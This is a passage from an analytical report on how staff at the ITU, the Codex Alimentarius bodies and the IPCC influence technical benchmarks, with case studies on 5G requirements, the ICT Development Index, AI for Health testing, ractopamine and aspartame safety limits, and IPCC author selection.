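| Messages delivered on time, for critical uses | 99.999 per cent | 99.999 to 99.99999 per cent |

How hard a requirement is to meet depends as much on the test conditions as on the target number. India's delegates argued that the usual rural test, with base stations about 1.7 kilometres apart, didn't represent Indian villages. The group added a test with stations 6 kilometres apart, which candidates had to pass. TSDSI, an Indian standards body, then submitted 5Gi, a variant of mainstream 5G that it had tuned for large rural cells. A member had thus helped to write a test that suited the technology it later entered. This was open and proper, and the new test may well have been fairer to rural users.

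Most of the industry supported the technology from 3GPP, an alliance of regional standards bodies. China and South Korea submitted versions that the working party judged technically identical to it. Two other candidates were a European system that grew out of cordless telephones (DECT) and a system from Nufront, a Chinese company. The evaluation groups couldn't determine whether these two met the requirements, and the working party gave both more time. The first 5G list, in 2021, contained the 3GPP technology and India's 5Gi, and a revision in 2022 added the DECT system but not Nufront's. Indian operators had little interest in buying special equipment for 5Gi, and 3GPP added 5Gi's main features to its own specifications.

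Staff registered the evaluators, published their reports and kept the process on schedule, but there is little sign that they chose any of the numbers. The evaluation groups were independent of the staff, but several were national or industry associations whose members included companies that had helped to design the leading candidate.

The 4G case suggests that ITU staff have only weak control even over the name of a generation. The ITU had set demanding requirements for 4G, including a peak speed of about 1 gigabit per second for slow-moving users, and in October 2010 it accepted two technologies as meeting them. American operators were already selling slower networks as 4G, and their marketing had settled how the term was used by that December, when the ITU stated that it could also cover earlier systems that clearly improved on 3G.

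The working party has until the end of 2026 to turn its 6G targets into minimum requirements. Candidate technologies can then be submitted from 2027 to early 2029, and final specifications are due in 2030. The 2023 framework also included capabilities without target values, such as support for AI and the ability to sense nearby objects. Tests for these will be harder to agree on than a test of download speed.

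### The ICT Development Index: staff set the test

The other benchmark measured countries' progress in information and communication technology (ICT). Member states asked for a single index in 2006. Staff in the Development Bureau, with outside experts, decided what went into it and published the first edition of the ICT Development Index in 2009. It combined 11 indicators in three groups. Access to networks counted for 40 per cent of the score, use of them for 40 per cent and skills for 20 per cent.

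Weights like these can decide which country ranks higher. Suppose country A scores 9 out of 10 for access, 5 for use and 7 for skills, while country B scores 6, 7.5 and 6. Under the ITU's weights, A gets 7.0 and B gets 6.6. If access counted for 20 per cent and use for 60, A would get 6.2 and B 6.9. No weighting is neutral, and delegates did not choose the ITU's. Ministers cared about the rankings because newspapers reported them and opposition politicians quoted them.

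In 2017 an expert meeting agreed to expand the set to 14 indicators. Too many countries lacked data for the new ones, and the ITU didn't publish the index in 2018. Staff then failed more than once to agree a replacement with member states, so there was no new edition for six years. The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest set out how the ITU should develop the index and how members would approve it. The version published in December 2023 has ten indicators and drops the skills component. It scores each country out of 100 and lists countries alphabetically, without ranks.

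By the strict definition, staff had influence here. Members had told them to produce an index, but not this particular one, and for about eight years the staff's choices determined which governments could boast about their results. Staff lost much of that influence once enough members objected, as delegation theory predicts.

Members left the 5G process alone partly because they already controlled it. A company with billions at stake had engineers in the working party from the first meeting, while a ministry might notice the index only on the day its country fell six places. The 5G process also let those who stood to lose object before the result came out, whereas a country with a poor index score could only complain about the data or attack the method afterwards.

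### AI for Good

The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, a charity that runs technology competitions. Governments had not yet agreed on what the ITU should do about AI. At the Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai the following year, they discussed a resolution on AI but couldn't agree on one, and the summits continued without it. The members adopted their first plenipotentiary resolution on AI, ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), five years after the first summit. At the 2024 standardization assembly, they encouraged continued support for the AI for Good platform.

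The summit is the best evidence that ITU staff changed the organisation's agenda. They started it without an order from any conference, the members could have chosen to do nothing, and the staff's version survived. Some doubt remains because the staff had outside support. Companies liked the exposure, the Swiss government co-convenes the summit, and other UN agencies lent their names to it. If the ITU hadn't held it, another agency might have.

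ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the Council in March, lists more than 100 AI activities and 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or under way. Over 11,000 people attended the 2025 summit and a UN event alongside it, and more than 40 staff help to put together the AI for Good programme. The ITU is also part of the secretariat for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The same report requests more money. This resembles the pattern Hawkins and colleagues describe, in which staff acquire a task, build expertise in it and then use that expertise to justify a request for resources. But members also want this work, and many smaller governments have few other sources of training.

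These numbers are weak evidence of influence on evaluation. The AI for Health focus group is a better case, since its purpose was to design tests. ITU-T's multimedia study group created it in July 2018, two months after that year's summit, and WHO joined as a partner. The chair was Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer who had helped to write the ITU's most successful video compression standard and had co-written *The Tactile Internet*. He was plainly qualified, and the office already knew him, as one would expect from the theory that the same experts are called on repeatedly.

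The group set out to test medical AI on data its developers had never seen. Specialists in a topic, such as skin disease or tuberculosis, would define the task and the measure of success, then collect test cases with reliable diagnoses. A developer would submit a trained system, and the organisers would run it on the hidden cases and return only a score. This prevents a common and often accidental form of cheating, in which a system was trained on the test answers.

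Even when test data is hidden, someone has to choose which cases it includes, and that choice affects the score. A hypothetical skin-cancer system that is right 90 per cent of the time on light skin and 60 per cent on dark skin would score 87 per cent if 900 of 1,000 test images showed light skin, but 75 per cent if the images were split evenly. In this group, the topic specialists chose the mix, while staff ran the meetings and the paperwork. Many of the specialists came from universities and start-ups. An employee of Ada Health, a Berlin company that sells a symptom checker, led the group that designed the test for symptom checkers.

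The group covered more than twenty topics in five years. Good medical test data was hard to collect and share, and much of the group's output was guidance and prototypes. It had no power to turn its framework into a compulsory test. In 2023 the ITU, WHO and the UN's intellectual property agency replaced the group with a Global Initiative on AI for Health, which continues to promote common guidelines.

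The ITU's more recent work on AI testing stays closer to telecoms. One study group is developing a framework for benchmarking generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in telecoms, and another has a new standard on metrics for monitoring machine learning. This work depends on members' contributions, as any Recommendation does. Staff have more discretion over the ITU's AI Readiness framework, which assesses how well prepared countries and industries are to use AI and weights the factors based on case studies. Its design resembles that of the early ICT Development Index, and a published country ranking would probably meet similar objections.

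### Do written contributions decide the agenda?

The ITU describes its standards work as driven by members' contributions and consensus, in a release from the 2024 assembly that eTrade for all reprinted as *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. DNSRF agrees that national delegations do most of the work, but adds that a small number of countries compete to steer it while Africa, South America and the Pacific islands barely take part.

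ITU's members, rather than its staff, largely decide the content of its standards, as one failed proposal shows. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed that ITU-T study "New IP", a redesign of the rules for carrying data across the internet. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it would duplicate existing work and could give states more control over traffic. By the end of 2020 study groups had declined to take it up, and the staff's preferences had made no obvious difference.

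The record on AI is similar. The 2022 resolution combined texts from the United States and Canada with one from European governments. In 2024 Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a separate resolution on AI standards for the New Delhi assembly, and the published document lists a US State Department official as the contact (ITU, 2024). Two years later the American position had changed completely. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by Anthony Rutkowski, reports that the United States asked the Doha conference to bar ITU work on AI governance, regulation and ethics, and to replace "artificial intelligence" in the text with "super intelligence". Five other proposals on the resolution, including one from China, India and Vietnam, were more modest.

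In Doha in November 2026, members gave the ITU a narrow but positive mandate on AI. According to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), they made secure and interoperable AI a priority and agreed to support AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. The published summary mentions AI standards but not AI governance, regulation or ethics. This could mean that the Americans got part of what they wanted, or only that the summary is short. CircleID notes that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional text of the decisions. Staff had asked for more money for AI in March, but in November they were waiting for governments to decide what work they could do.

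The elections strengthened the position of those already in charge of this work. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she had no challenger and that the United States sponsored her. Onoe also stood unopposed and will direct the standardization Bureau until the end of 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). He spent most of his career at the Japanese telecoms group NTT. Japan nominated him and pays the second-largest contribution to the ITU, after the United States. Newcomers from Bahrain, France and Estonia took the other three posts.

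But members did not order the first AI summit or set the weights in the 2009 index through written contributions. Staff did both with loose instructions from members or none, and neither needed a Recommendation. Members later endorsed one and stopped the other.

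## Who picks the experts and the safety measures behind Codex food standards?

ITU staff had their clearest influence over a benchmark they built themselves, but the Codex Secretariat in Rome builds almost no benchmarks. Other officials at FAO and WHO recruit the scientists who work out how much of a substance people can safely eat, and governments run the committees that turn those doses into limits for food. The officials who manage the expert bodies therefore probably affect the numbers in food standards more than the Codex Secretariat does. They share that influence with the scientists they choose and the companies that supply much of the data.

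### Rome, the host governments and the expert bodies

Codex members have no vote on the Codex Secretary, whereas ITU members elect their top officials. The heads of FAO and WHO appoint the Secretary from their own staffs, under a rule that dates back at least to the 1995 edition of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual*. They also prepare the provisional agenda for each session, although any member can ask to add an item.

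Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, noted that the Codex Secretariat was not a clearly separate unit within FAO before 2002, and counted six professional and seven support staff there in 2008. Its core professional staff has hardly grown in the eighteen years since, and governments have supplied much of the extra help.

For each committee that a government hosts, the Commission designates the host, which appoints the chair and pays the operating costs, according to FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023). The Commission reviews these designations at every session, but hosts tend to stay. Canada has hosted the committee on food labelling since 1964 and Hungary the committee on methods of analysis since 1972, according to FAO and WHO's *60 years of standards* (2023). The United States hosted the committee on processed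 fruits and vegetables from the early 1960s until South Korea took over in the past year or so. If outlasting the delegates brings influence in Codex, host ministries could gain it as easily as the secretariat in Rome.

FAO and WHO officials, some in Rome and some in Geneva, also serve as secretariats to the four standing expert bodies:

- JECFA, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (1956), which also covers contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs;
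- JMPR, the joint meeting on pesticide residues (1963);
- JEMRA, the joint meetings on microbiological risk (2000);
- JEMNU, the joint meetings on nutrition (2010).

FAO and WHO each pay for their share of this work and governments add money, according to FAO's *Scientific advice*.

### Who writes at each step

A Codex text normally goes through eight steps. The Secretariat handles the papers at most of them but writes little of the substance.

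| Step | What happens | Who does the writing or deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission approves new work | A member government or committee writes the proposal, and the Executive Committee, a smaller group of members, reviews it |
| 2 | The first draft | Usually volunteer governments. For pesticide and veterinary drug limits, JMPR or JECFA |
| 3 | Comments | Governments and observer organisations |
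| 4 | The committee amends the draft | Delegates, under the host government's chair |
| 5 | The Commission adopts it as a draft standard | Governments, after another review |
| 6 and 7 | A second round of comments and amendments | The same people as in steps 3 and 4 |
| 8 | Final adoption | Governments |

The Commission can skip steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote, as it did for 19 of the 37 standards it adopted in 2008. Pereira points out that very little remains to discuss by the time a text reaches the Commission, because delegates have already argued over it in committee.

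The second step matters most here. The manual makes the Secretariat responsible for arranging the first draft, a job the Codex Alimentarius Commission gave to the committee itself in an older version of the procedure. The staff mostly find someone else to write the draft. The Hungarian government's *A Codex Alimentarius munkarendje*, a guide for Hungarian participants, explains that a country volunteers and, if the committee accepts it, that country's experts prepare the first draft. Much of the drafting happens in electronic working groups, where a lead country circulates versions by email or online between meetings.

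For pesticides and veterinary drugs, the Secretariat instead distributes the limits that JMPR or JECFA recommends, so the expert body's number becomes the draft. Dairy standards are another exception, because the Secretariat distributes the recommendations of the International Dairy Federation, an association of the dairy sector. Codex inherited this arrangement. The federation had begun work on international rules for milk products in 1954, and the first standards that Codex adopted, in 1966, were all for cheeses. Governments have begun to question the arrangement. Leprêtre (2025), a lawyer's summary of a Codex meeting, reports that New Zealand and the United States offered to help write a paper on the federation's place in the second step. The Commission has meanwhile revived its committee on milk.

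The Secretariat has more freedom over the rules themselves. It prepares each edition of the manual, which has grown from about 17,500 words in 1968 to more than 60,000. In 2025 it listed every section it considered out of date and proposed what to do about each, and the responsible committee sent changes to four sections forward for adoption. The Secretariat also reviews the standards of committees that have stopped meeting and judges whether any need amending. Most of these changes are editorial, but by making them the staff come to know the manual better than anyone else.

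### How JECFA evaluates a substance

An evaluation starts when a Codex committee puts a substance on a priority list. JECFA's two secretaries, one at FAO and one at WHO, then publish a call for data. The company that makes the substance generally supplies the data, because it has paid for the studies that national regulators demand.

The secretaries then choose members for each meeting to suit the substances on the agenda. They choose from a roster of successful applicants, which FAO and WHO renew every five years. They also assign each substance to a drafting author, who reads the dossier and the published research and writes a long assessment, called a monograph, before the meeting. For a veterinary drug, some experts deal with its toxicity and others with the residues it leaves in meat. The committee goes through the drafts, agrees its conclusions and publishes them.

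Who drafts a monograph could matter a good deal, because colleagues will correct a mistake in the draft but are less likely to notice a study that the author left out. Staff rarely have a free choice of author, though, because few people know a given class of drugs well, and fewer can spare the weeks that a monograph takes.

For ractopamine, the staff found a specialist. Ungemach, a professor of pharmacology at Leipzig who had published on closely related drugs, prepared the first draft of JECFA's 2004 assessment, *Ractopamine (addendum)*. Most of the ractopamine studies he cited were unpublished reports that Elanco, the manufacturer, had submitted.

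### From six volunteers to a safe dose

Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle in the last weeks before slaughter to make the meat leaner. It acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main worry for people who eat the meat is its effect on the heart. JECFA reviewed the drug in the early 1990s and declined to set a safe dose because the evidence did not show a dose that had no effects. It asked for more data, including on humans.

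The result that JECFA wanted was an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount that a person can eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The calculation is the same as for the toxin in dried mango:

ADI = highest dose with no observed effect ÷ safety factor

For ractopamine, the no-effect dose came from people instead of animals. Six healthy men took single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, at least two days apart, while researchers measured their hearts with ultrasound. At 10 milligrams, the heart's contractions became slightly quicker. At 5 milligrams, the researchers found no change. The men weighed 75 kilograms on average, so 5 milligrams came to 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. (Ungemach's table gives the top dose as 597 micrograms per kilogram when 40 milligrams divided by 75 kilograms is 533, but this slip doesn't affect the result, which depends on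 the lowest dose.)

JECFA divided by 10 to allow for differences between people, and by a further 5 to protect sensitive people and to allow for the very small sample of six volunteers. That gives 67 ÷ 50 = 1.34, which the committee rounded down by about a quarter to 1 microgram per kilogram per day. A total factor of 100 would have given about 0.7, and a factor of 10 nearly 7.

The next stage converts the daily allowance, 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person, into limits for meat. JECFA assumed a very heavy meat eater, who eats 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver, 50 grams of kidney and 50 grams of fat every day. It recommended limits of 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. Liver at the limit would supply 4 micrograms of the drug. But in cattle liver, the unchanged drug makes up only about 15 per cent of the residue, and the rest is breakdown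 products. If assessors treat these as being as potent as the drug, the liver counts as about 27 micrograms, close to half of the daily allowance. An assumption about diet or breakdown products can therefore change a limit as much as the safety factor does.

China objected to one of these assumptions because the standard diet contains no lung, which many people in China eat. In 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to review Chinese data on residues in pigs, and JECFA's secretariat requested the figures. According to a US government paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), JECFA found the Chinese data consistent with what it already had and kept its limits, but added that a separate limit for lung might be necessary if people ate a lot of it.

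In 2009 EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, concluded that the volunteer study could not support an ADI and that the weaknesses in the data would undermine any proposed limit. The EU's medicines agency endorsed this finding. EFSA's panel agreed with JECFA, however, that the drug did not directly cause cancer.

This is fairly close to a test of whether it matters who picks the experts. Two panels read largely the same evidence, and one set a safe dose while the other refused to. The comparison shows that a different choice of competent experts could have left Codex without a safe dose. But the panels differed in their political surroundings as well as their membership, because the EU had banned growth promoters of this type in 1996. The comparison also doesn't show that FAO or WHO staff chose their experts with a result in mind.

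### The benchmark dose

EFSA's complaint was partly about a general weakness of no-effect doses, which can only be doses the study tested. The volunteers' hearts responded at 10 milligrams but not visibly at 5, so the real threshold could have been 6 or 9, or it could have been below 5, with an effect too small to detect in six men.

Small studies also make a substance look safer than it is. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of ten animals has about a 35 per cent chance of showing no harm (0.9 to the tenth power). With fifty animals, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A company that runs a small, noisy study may therefore get a higher "no-effect" dose than a company that runs a good one.

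Toxicologists have therefore moved towards the benchmark dose, a statistical method that dates from the 1980s. An assessor picks a small effect, such as 5 per cent more animals with tumours than in the untreated group. The assessor then fits a curve to the results at all doses, estimates the dose that would produce that effect, and uses the lower end of the estimate's margin of error. A poor study has a wide margin and gives a lower, more cautious dose, so companies have a reason to produce better data.

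JECFA had used the method for ractopamine in mice. Female mice developed benign tumours of the womb at every dose, so there was no no-effect level:

| Daily dose (milligrams per kilogram) | Mice with tumours, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 5 |
| 175 | 8 |
| 1,085 | 10 |

From these results JECFA calculated a benchmark dose of 201 milligrams. This looks odd, because mice on only 35 milligrams had a tumour rate nearly 7 percentage points above the untreated group. That difference was five cases against one, which could be chance, and the fitted curve smoothed it out. Another curve might have given a much lower dose, but the choice made no practical difference here, since even 35 milligrams is 35,000 times the ADI.

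It could have made a difference in the case of the six men. The same study gave a statistical estimate of the no-effect dose for the speed of the heart's contractions: 96 micrograms per kilogram, with a range of 35 to 156. Dividing the lower end by 50 gives an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0.7 micrograms per kilogram instead of 1.

Using a benchmark dose moves some choices from the people who design a study to the people who assess it. The assessors must choose the curve, the size of effect and the margin of error, and often do so by following a methods manual. One sentence in such a manual can affect hundreds of substances. JMPR alone has recommended 300 to 500 new pesticide limits a year. FAO and WHO last updated their joint methods for assessing chemicals in 2020, with the help of experts. Governments keep some control because the Codex manual also contains policies that member states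 adopted to tell JECFA and JMPR how to treat certain questions, including veterinary drug residues.

### Why a voluntary limit became worth fighting over

Codex standards are voluntary, and for thirty years governments could mostly ignore the ones they disliked. This changed in 1995, when a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement, named Codex as the source of international food safety standards. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that it is legal. A country may set a stricter rule, but if an exporter complains, it must justify the rule with a scientific risk assessment.

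The beef hormones dispute soon tested this. In 1995 the Commission approved limits for several growth hormones by 33 votes to 29, in a secret ballot. The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO. In 1998 the appeals body ruled that governments need not copy Codex standards, but that the EU had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada responded with extra tariffs on European goods.

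Pereira argued that the appeals body's rulings make it "virtually impossible" for regulators to set stricter rules than Codex. That seems too strong, since the EU kept its rule. But keeping it was expensive, and other importers with less money and fewer scientists might well have given in. A Codex vote thus shifts the burden of proof, which makes the limits, and the expert findings behind them, more valuable to exporters. Staff at FAO and WHO gained importance without doing anything, because governments negotiated a trade treaty that gave legal consequences to the advice JECFA's secretaries organised.

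### The ractopamine vote

By 2008 the ractopamine limits had reached the Commission. The United States was their main supporter and also hosts the committee that handled them. Supporters said that JECFA had done the science and that the Commission should respect it. The EU, China and others would not agree, and because the Commission works by consensus, their opposition delayed the limits for years.

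The Commission tried mediation through a small group called the friends of the chair. The EU complained of irregularities and said the process had not always been transparent or neutral (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). The United States then called for a vote. Codex rarely votes, so delegates first had to decide whether to hold one at all. Taiwan Thinktank's *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that 64 members wanted to make that decision by secret ballot, 54 did not and 6 abstained. The session ended without adopting any limits.

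In July 2012 the Commission voted on the limits themselves and adopted them by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India, Russia and European countries among the opponents. The EU kept its ban on the drug after the vote.

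The vote shows that staff could not make governments agree. They had organised a full assessment and a second review of the Chinese data, and almost half of the voting members still voted no. Many of the objections had little to do with whether the right dose was 1 microgram or 0.7. European consumers did not want growth drugs in meat at all, and some countries wanted to protect their pig farmers.

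However, the Commission adopted JECFA's recommended limits of 10, 40 and 90 unchanged eight years later (UN News 2012). In terms of the agenda-setter model, the experts made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Delegates had no realistic way to amend it, since a government that proposed 5 for muscle would have needed its own toxicologists and a different safe dose to justify the change. Experts therefore controlled the content of the standard, while governments decided whether to adopt one. The staff controlled the selection of the experts, and how much that affected the outcome depends on what another panel would have recommended.

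### Two answers about aspartame

Which body assesses a substance can matter more than which experts sit on it. In July 2023, two bodies linked to WHO published findings on the sweetener aspartame on the same day. IARC, WHO's cancer research agency, classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans. JECFA saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which it had set in 1981. Many newspapers reported the two findings as contradictory.

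The two bodies had answered different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all and how good the evidence is, regardless of how much people consume. It found limited evidence for aspartame, mainly from three studies that linked sweetened drinks to a type of liver cancer. JECFA assesses how much a person can safely eat. Its ADI of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight allows a 70-kilogram adult 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at about 200 to 300 milligrams each.

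They also used different evidence. IARC relies on research that anyone can read, while JECFA also accepts unpublished company studies, as it did for ractopamine. Company studies are often larger and better documented than academic ones, because regulators require this, but outsiders can't easily check them.

Codex uses JECFA's answer, partly for historical reasons and partly because setting a limit requires a number, which IARC doesn't supply. If governments had built food standards around IARC's question, they would now argue about which substances to ban or label instead of about doses. They chose JECFA's question when they set up JECFA and Codex in the 1950s and 1960s, and delegates don't vote on that choice now.

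### What the 2002 evaluation changed

Ten years before the ractopamine vote, FAO and WHO commissioned an evaluation of the Codex system. The *Report of the Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (Traill, Bedouin and colleagues, 2002) drew on visits to 24 countries and 103 replies to a questionnaire sent to 186 governments. Three of the five evaluators came from outside FAO and WHO. The evaluation found that members valued Codex greatly and rated the quality of its scientific advice highly. The main criticisms concerned speed, money and organisation.

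The expert bodies had backlogs and would soon face much more demand. The evaluators wanted FAO and WHO to spend at least $2.5 million more on them every two years, and to make expert advice more independent and transparent. They also wanted to separate more clearly the scientists' job of assessing risks from the delegates' job of deciding what to do about them. For the Codex Secretariat, they recommended more staff, more senior staff and an extra $1.4 million every two years, so that it could take on a stronger executive role.

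Some of this happened. The Commission began to meet every year in 2003 instead of every two years. Since it revised its procedure in 2004, proposals for new work have needed a written case and a timetable, normally of no more than five years, and the Executive Committee checks progress. Electronic working groups do much of the drafting between sessions, as Traill and colleagues had suggested. In 2007 FAO and WHO published a framework for scientific advice, which commits them to balancing skills and regions on their panels and recording minority opinions.

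But the Secretariat never really became stronger, judging by its size. The Commission also ignored the proposal to require a two-thirds majority in any vote on a standard. Under that rule, the ractopamine limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, but they received 69.

The current rules for choosing experts leave much to the judgement of FAO and WHO staff. Experts must declare their financial and professional interests before a meeting. Staff then decide whether to exclude an expert, limit what they may discuss or just record the interest. A rule that excluded everyone with any link to industry would be easier to apply, but it would remove many of the people who have worked with the substance being assessed. Staff also have to balance excellence against geographical representation, and the framework puts excellence first.

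A shortage of willing experts probably limits staff more than any of these rules do. Ye Guibiao, the FAO officer who works with JMPR, says in *60 years of standards* that experts often do the work as volunteers "during personal time". That favours people whose employers, such as government agencies and universities in richer countries, let them count it as part of the job. JMPR already receives more requests than it can handle. Soren Madsen, Ye's counterpart at WHO, suggests that Codex find a way to drop old and little-used pesticides without fully re-evaluating them, which would free experts for newer ones. Governments would have to agree to that, since the limit for an old pesticide may still matter a great deal to a farmer who uses it.

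## Who writes and selects at the IPCC?

FAO and WHO staff recruit the scientists whose numbers end up in food standards. At the IPCC, the staff who help choose the experts mostly work in the host-funded Technical Support Units (TSUs), which manage each report from author selection to the final edit. The permanent Secretariat in Geneva is nearly as old as the IPCC but has become less involved in the science over the years. Authors and governments had more influence than either group of staff on the benchmarks that came out of IPCC reports, with one partial exception in Japan.

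### Five groups of people

The 195 member governments form the Panel, which meets once or twice a year. Only about half regularly send anyone, and perhaps a quarter take an active part. For each assessment cycle, which lasts five to seven years or more, the Panel elects a Bureau of 34 experts, including the IPCC Chair, three vice-chairs and the leaders of four teams. Three Working Groups respectively assess the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it (mitigation). The fourth team, the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, writes the methods for counting emissions. Each team has two co-chairs, by convention one from a developed and one from a developing country.

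Several hundred authors write the reports, unpaid and alongside their normal jobs. Each team has a technical support unit (TSU) of roughly five to fifteen people, usually in or near the institute where the developed-country co-chair works. The Secretariat mainly handles meetings, money and travel for everyone.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) follows a report through its last stage. Hughes studied the IPCC for twelve years and held 41 interviews. Her interviewees drew her attention to the TSUs, which earlier researchers had barely mentioned. TSU staff are the only people who work full time on a report, while the co-chairs officially give half their time. The staff prepare the schedule, process the candidates, chase authors, edit chapters and assemble the finished volume. Governments and the Secretariat ask the TSU when they want to know how a chapter is going.

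However, TSU staff rarely stay long. Nearly all are new at the start of a cycle, and only a few have served in more than one unit. They know their report better than anyone else, but most leave when it's finished.

### Choosing the outline and the authors

A new assessment starts when governments decide to have one. The IPCC Chair writes a paper on what it should cover, with help from the Secretariat, which also compiles comments from governments and past authors. The Secretariat is probably closer to the content at this stage than at any later one. Invited experts then meet to draft an outline of chapter titles and bullet points, which the Panel amends and approves.

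Governments fight over outlines because an outline sets the topics authors cover. Before the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, many developed countries wanted authors to examine whether the usual division into developed and developing countries still made sense. Large emitters resisted any wording that would invite this, because the division affects who has to cut emissions.

Next, the Secretariat asks governments and observer organisations to nominate authors. For the seventh assessment, they nominated about 3,800 people. In August 2025 the IPCC named 664 of them, from 111 countries, to write or edit the three main reports.

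| Assessment | Nominated | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 3,598 | 831 | 23 per cent |
| Sixth | 2,858 | 721 | 25 per cent |
| Seventh | about 3,800 | 664 | about 18 per cent |

The co-chairs and other Bureau members of each Working Group choose chapter authors, and the TSU sorts the candidates. Its staff check publication records, often using measures such as citation counts. They match candidates to the bullet points in the outline and sometimes ask them informally about leading a chapter. The official criteria are a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a mix of new and experienced authors, and a balance of men and women (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022, *Participation*). TSUs also look for people to fill gaps when a chapter team has, say, no women or nobody from Africa.

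These criteria often conflict. Ranking by citations favours older researchers at rich universities, since it takes time, libraries and money to build a citation record. If a TSU ranks candidates within each region instead, different people rank highest. Outsiders can't easily see how each unit settles this. TSU staff therefore have discretion, and they probably use it, but nobody has shown that a different unit would have picked authors who reached different conclusions.

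Governments narrow the pool of candidates before any technical support unit sees it. Some pass on every application, others make their own selection first, and many poorer countries send no names. In one survey, about half of the developing countries had submitted nominations for the fourth assessment, compared with more than 90 per cent of the developed ones. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of authors in the sixth assessment.

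Authors then write several drafts. Outside experts comment on the first, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final version of the summary. The IPCC says more than 4,500 people registered to review the first draft of a special report on cities and sent over 30,000 comments. Authors have to answer each comment, and the TSU tracks whether they do.

For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve author meetings during the sixth assessment and held more than 200 interviews. The IPCC had kept earlier researchers out of such meetings. *Inside the IPCC* shows that authors do much of their work through informal networks, alongside the official procedures, so a TSU can't fully control what a chapter team decides, however well it plans the schedule.

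### Approving the summary line by line

Politicians generally read the Summary for Policymakers, which is about 30 pages for each Working Group. Few read the main reports, which run to thousands of pages. Governments accept the main report as a whole, but they must agree on every sentence of the summary. Staff project the text on a screen and highlight a passage, and the co-chair asks for objections. The process usually takes about five days and at least one night.

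The co-chairs, advised by the TSU, choose the team that drafts the summary and normally take two authors from each chapter. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of these drafters. The United States supplied 14 per cent, and Germany and Britain 10 per cent each. The governments of these countries also tend to send the most comments. In the fourth assessment, nine of the ten countries whose governments commented most on the physical science summary supplied 78 per cent of its authors.

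Co-chairs have several ways to protect a draft. Hughes describes how they time the release of the final version, because early release lets governments prepare objections and late release draws complaints. They may put a contentious section first to leave time for it. Experienced chairs start slowly and let delegates have their say, then rely on the trust this builds when time runs short. The TSU helps prepare a shared script for the podium and keeps chairs and authors in touch through a messaging app. Before the approval of the 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the Secretariat ran a training session with former chairs.

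Still, governments have changed summaries substantially. In 2014 they argued for days over figures that grouped countries by income, because the grouping drew attention to the growing emissions of middle-income countries such as China, and eventually left them out. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut nearly three quarters of the text on that subject.

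The rules make it much easier to cut than to add. Authors sit in the room and judge whether a change fits the underlying report, so a delegate can't insert a claim that the chapters don't support. But a delegate who keeps objecting can often get a sentence weakened or removed. In the agenda-setter model, the drafter loses much of its advantage when members can amend freely, but IPCC delegates can mostly only weaken or remove text. Drafters therefore have a lot of influence over what a summary could contain, while governments strongly influence which parts are left out. The figures that governments dropped in 2014 remained available in the main report.

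### Who pays for the support units

Up to the sixth assessment, only seven or eight countries had hosted a TSU, depending on how you count. The United States and Britain each supplied a Working Group co-chair in five of the six assessments. A unit's staff may change every cycle, but a ministry that has hosted one several times retains knowledge of how the process works.

Hosts also spoke more at one Panel session where researchers counted interventions. The most frequent speakers all had a member on the Bureau, and governments that co-chaired a Working Group and hosted its TSU spoke most often. Hosts may speak more partly because they hear about problems early from the TSU's staff, who regularly talk to the ministry that pays them. But governments that care about climate science are more likely both to host a TSU and to speak, so the pattern doesn't show that hosting increases a government's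 influence.

American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks give better evidence of what governments think they gain. Before the 2008 Bureau election, the United States wanted Chris Fields, an ecologist at Stanford, to co-chair the Working Group on impacts. It did not want an Iranian scientist as his co-chair, partly because that could complicate American funding for the group's support unit. US diplomats lobbied the IPCC Chair and several delegations and offered to consider their preferences for other posts. The Panel elected Fields and Vicente Barros, an Argentinian scientist. The cables show a government using its funding role to influence who runs an assessment, although Barros may well have won anyway.

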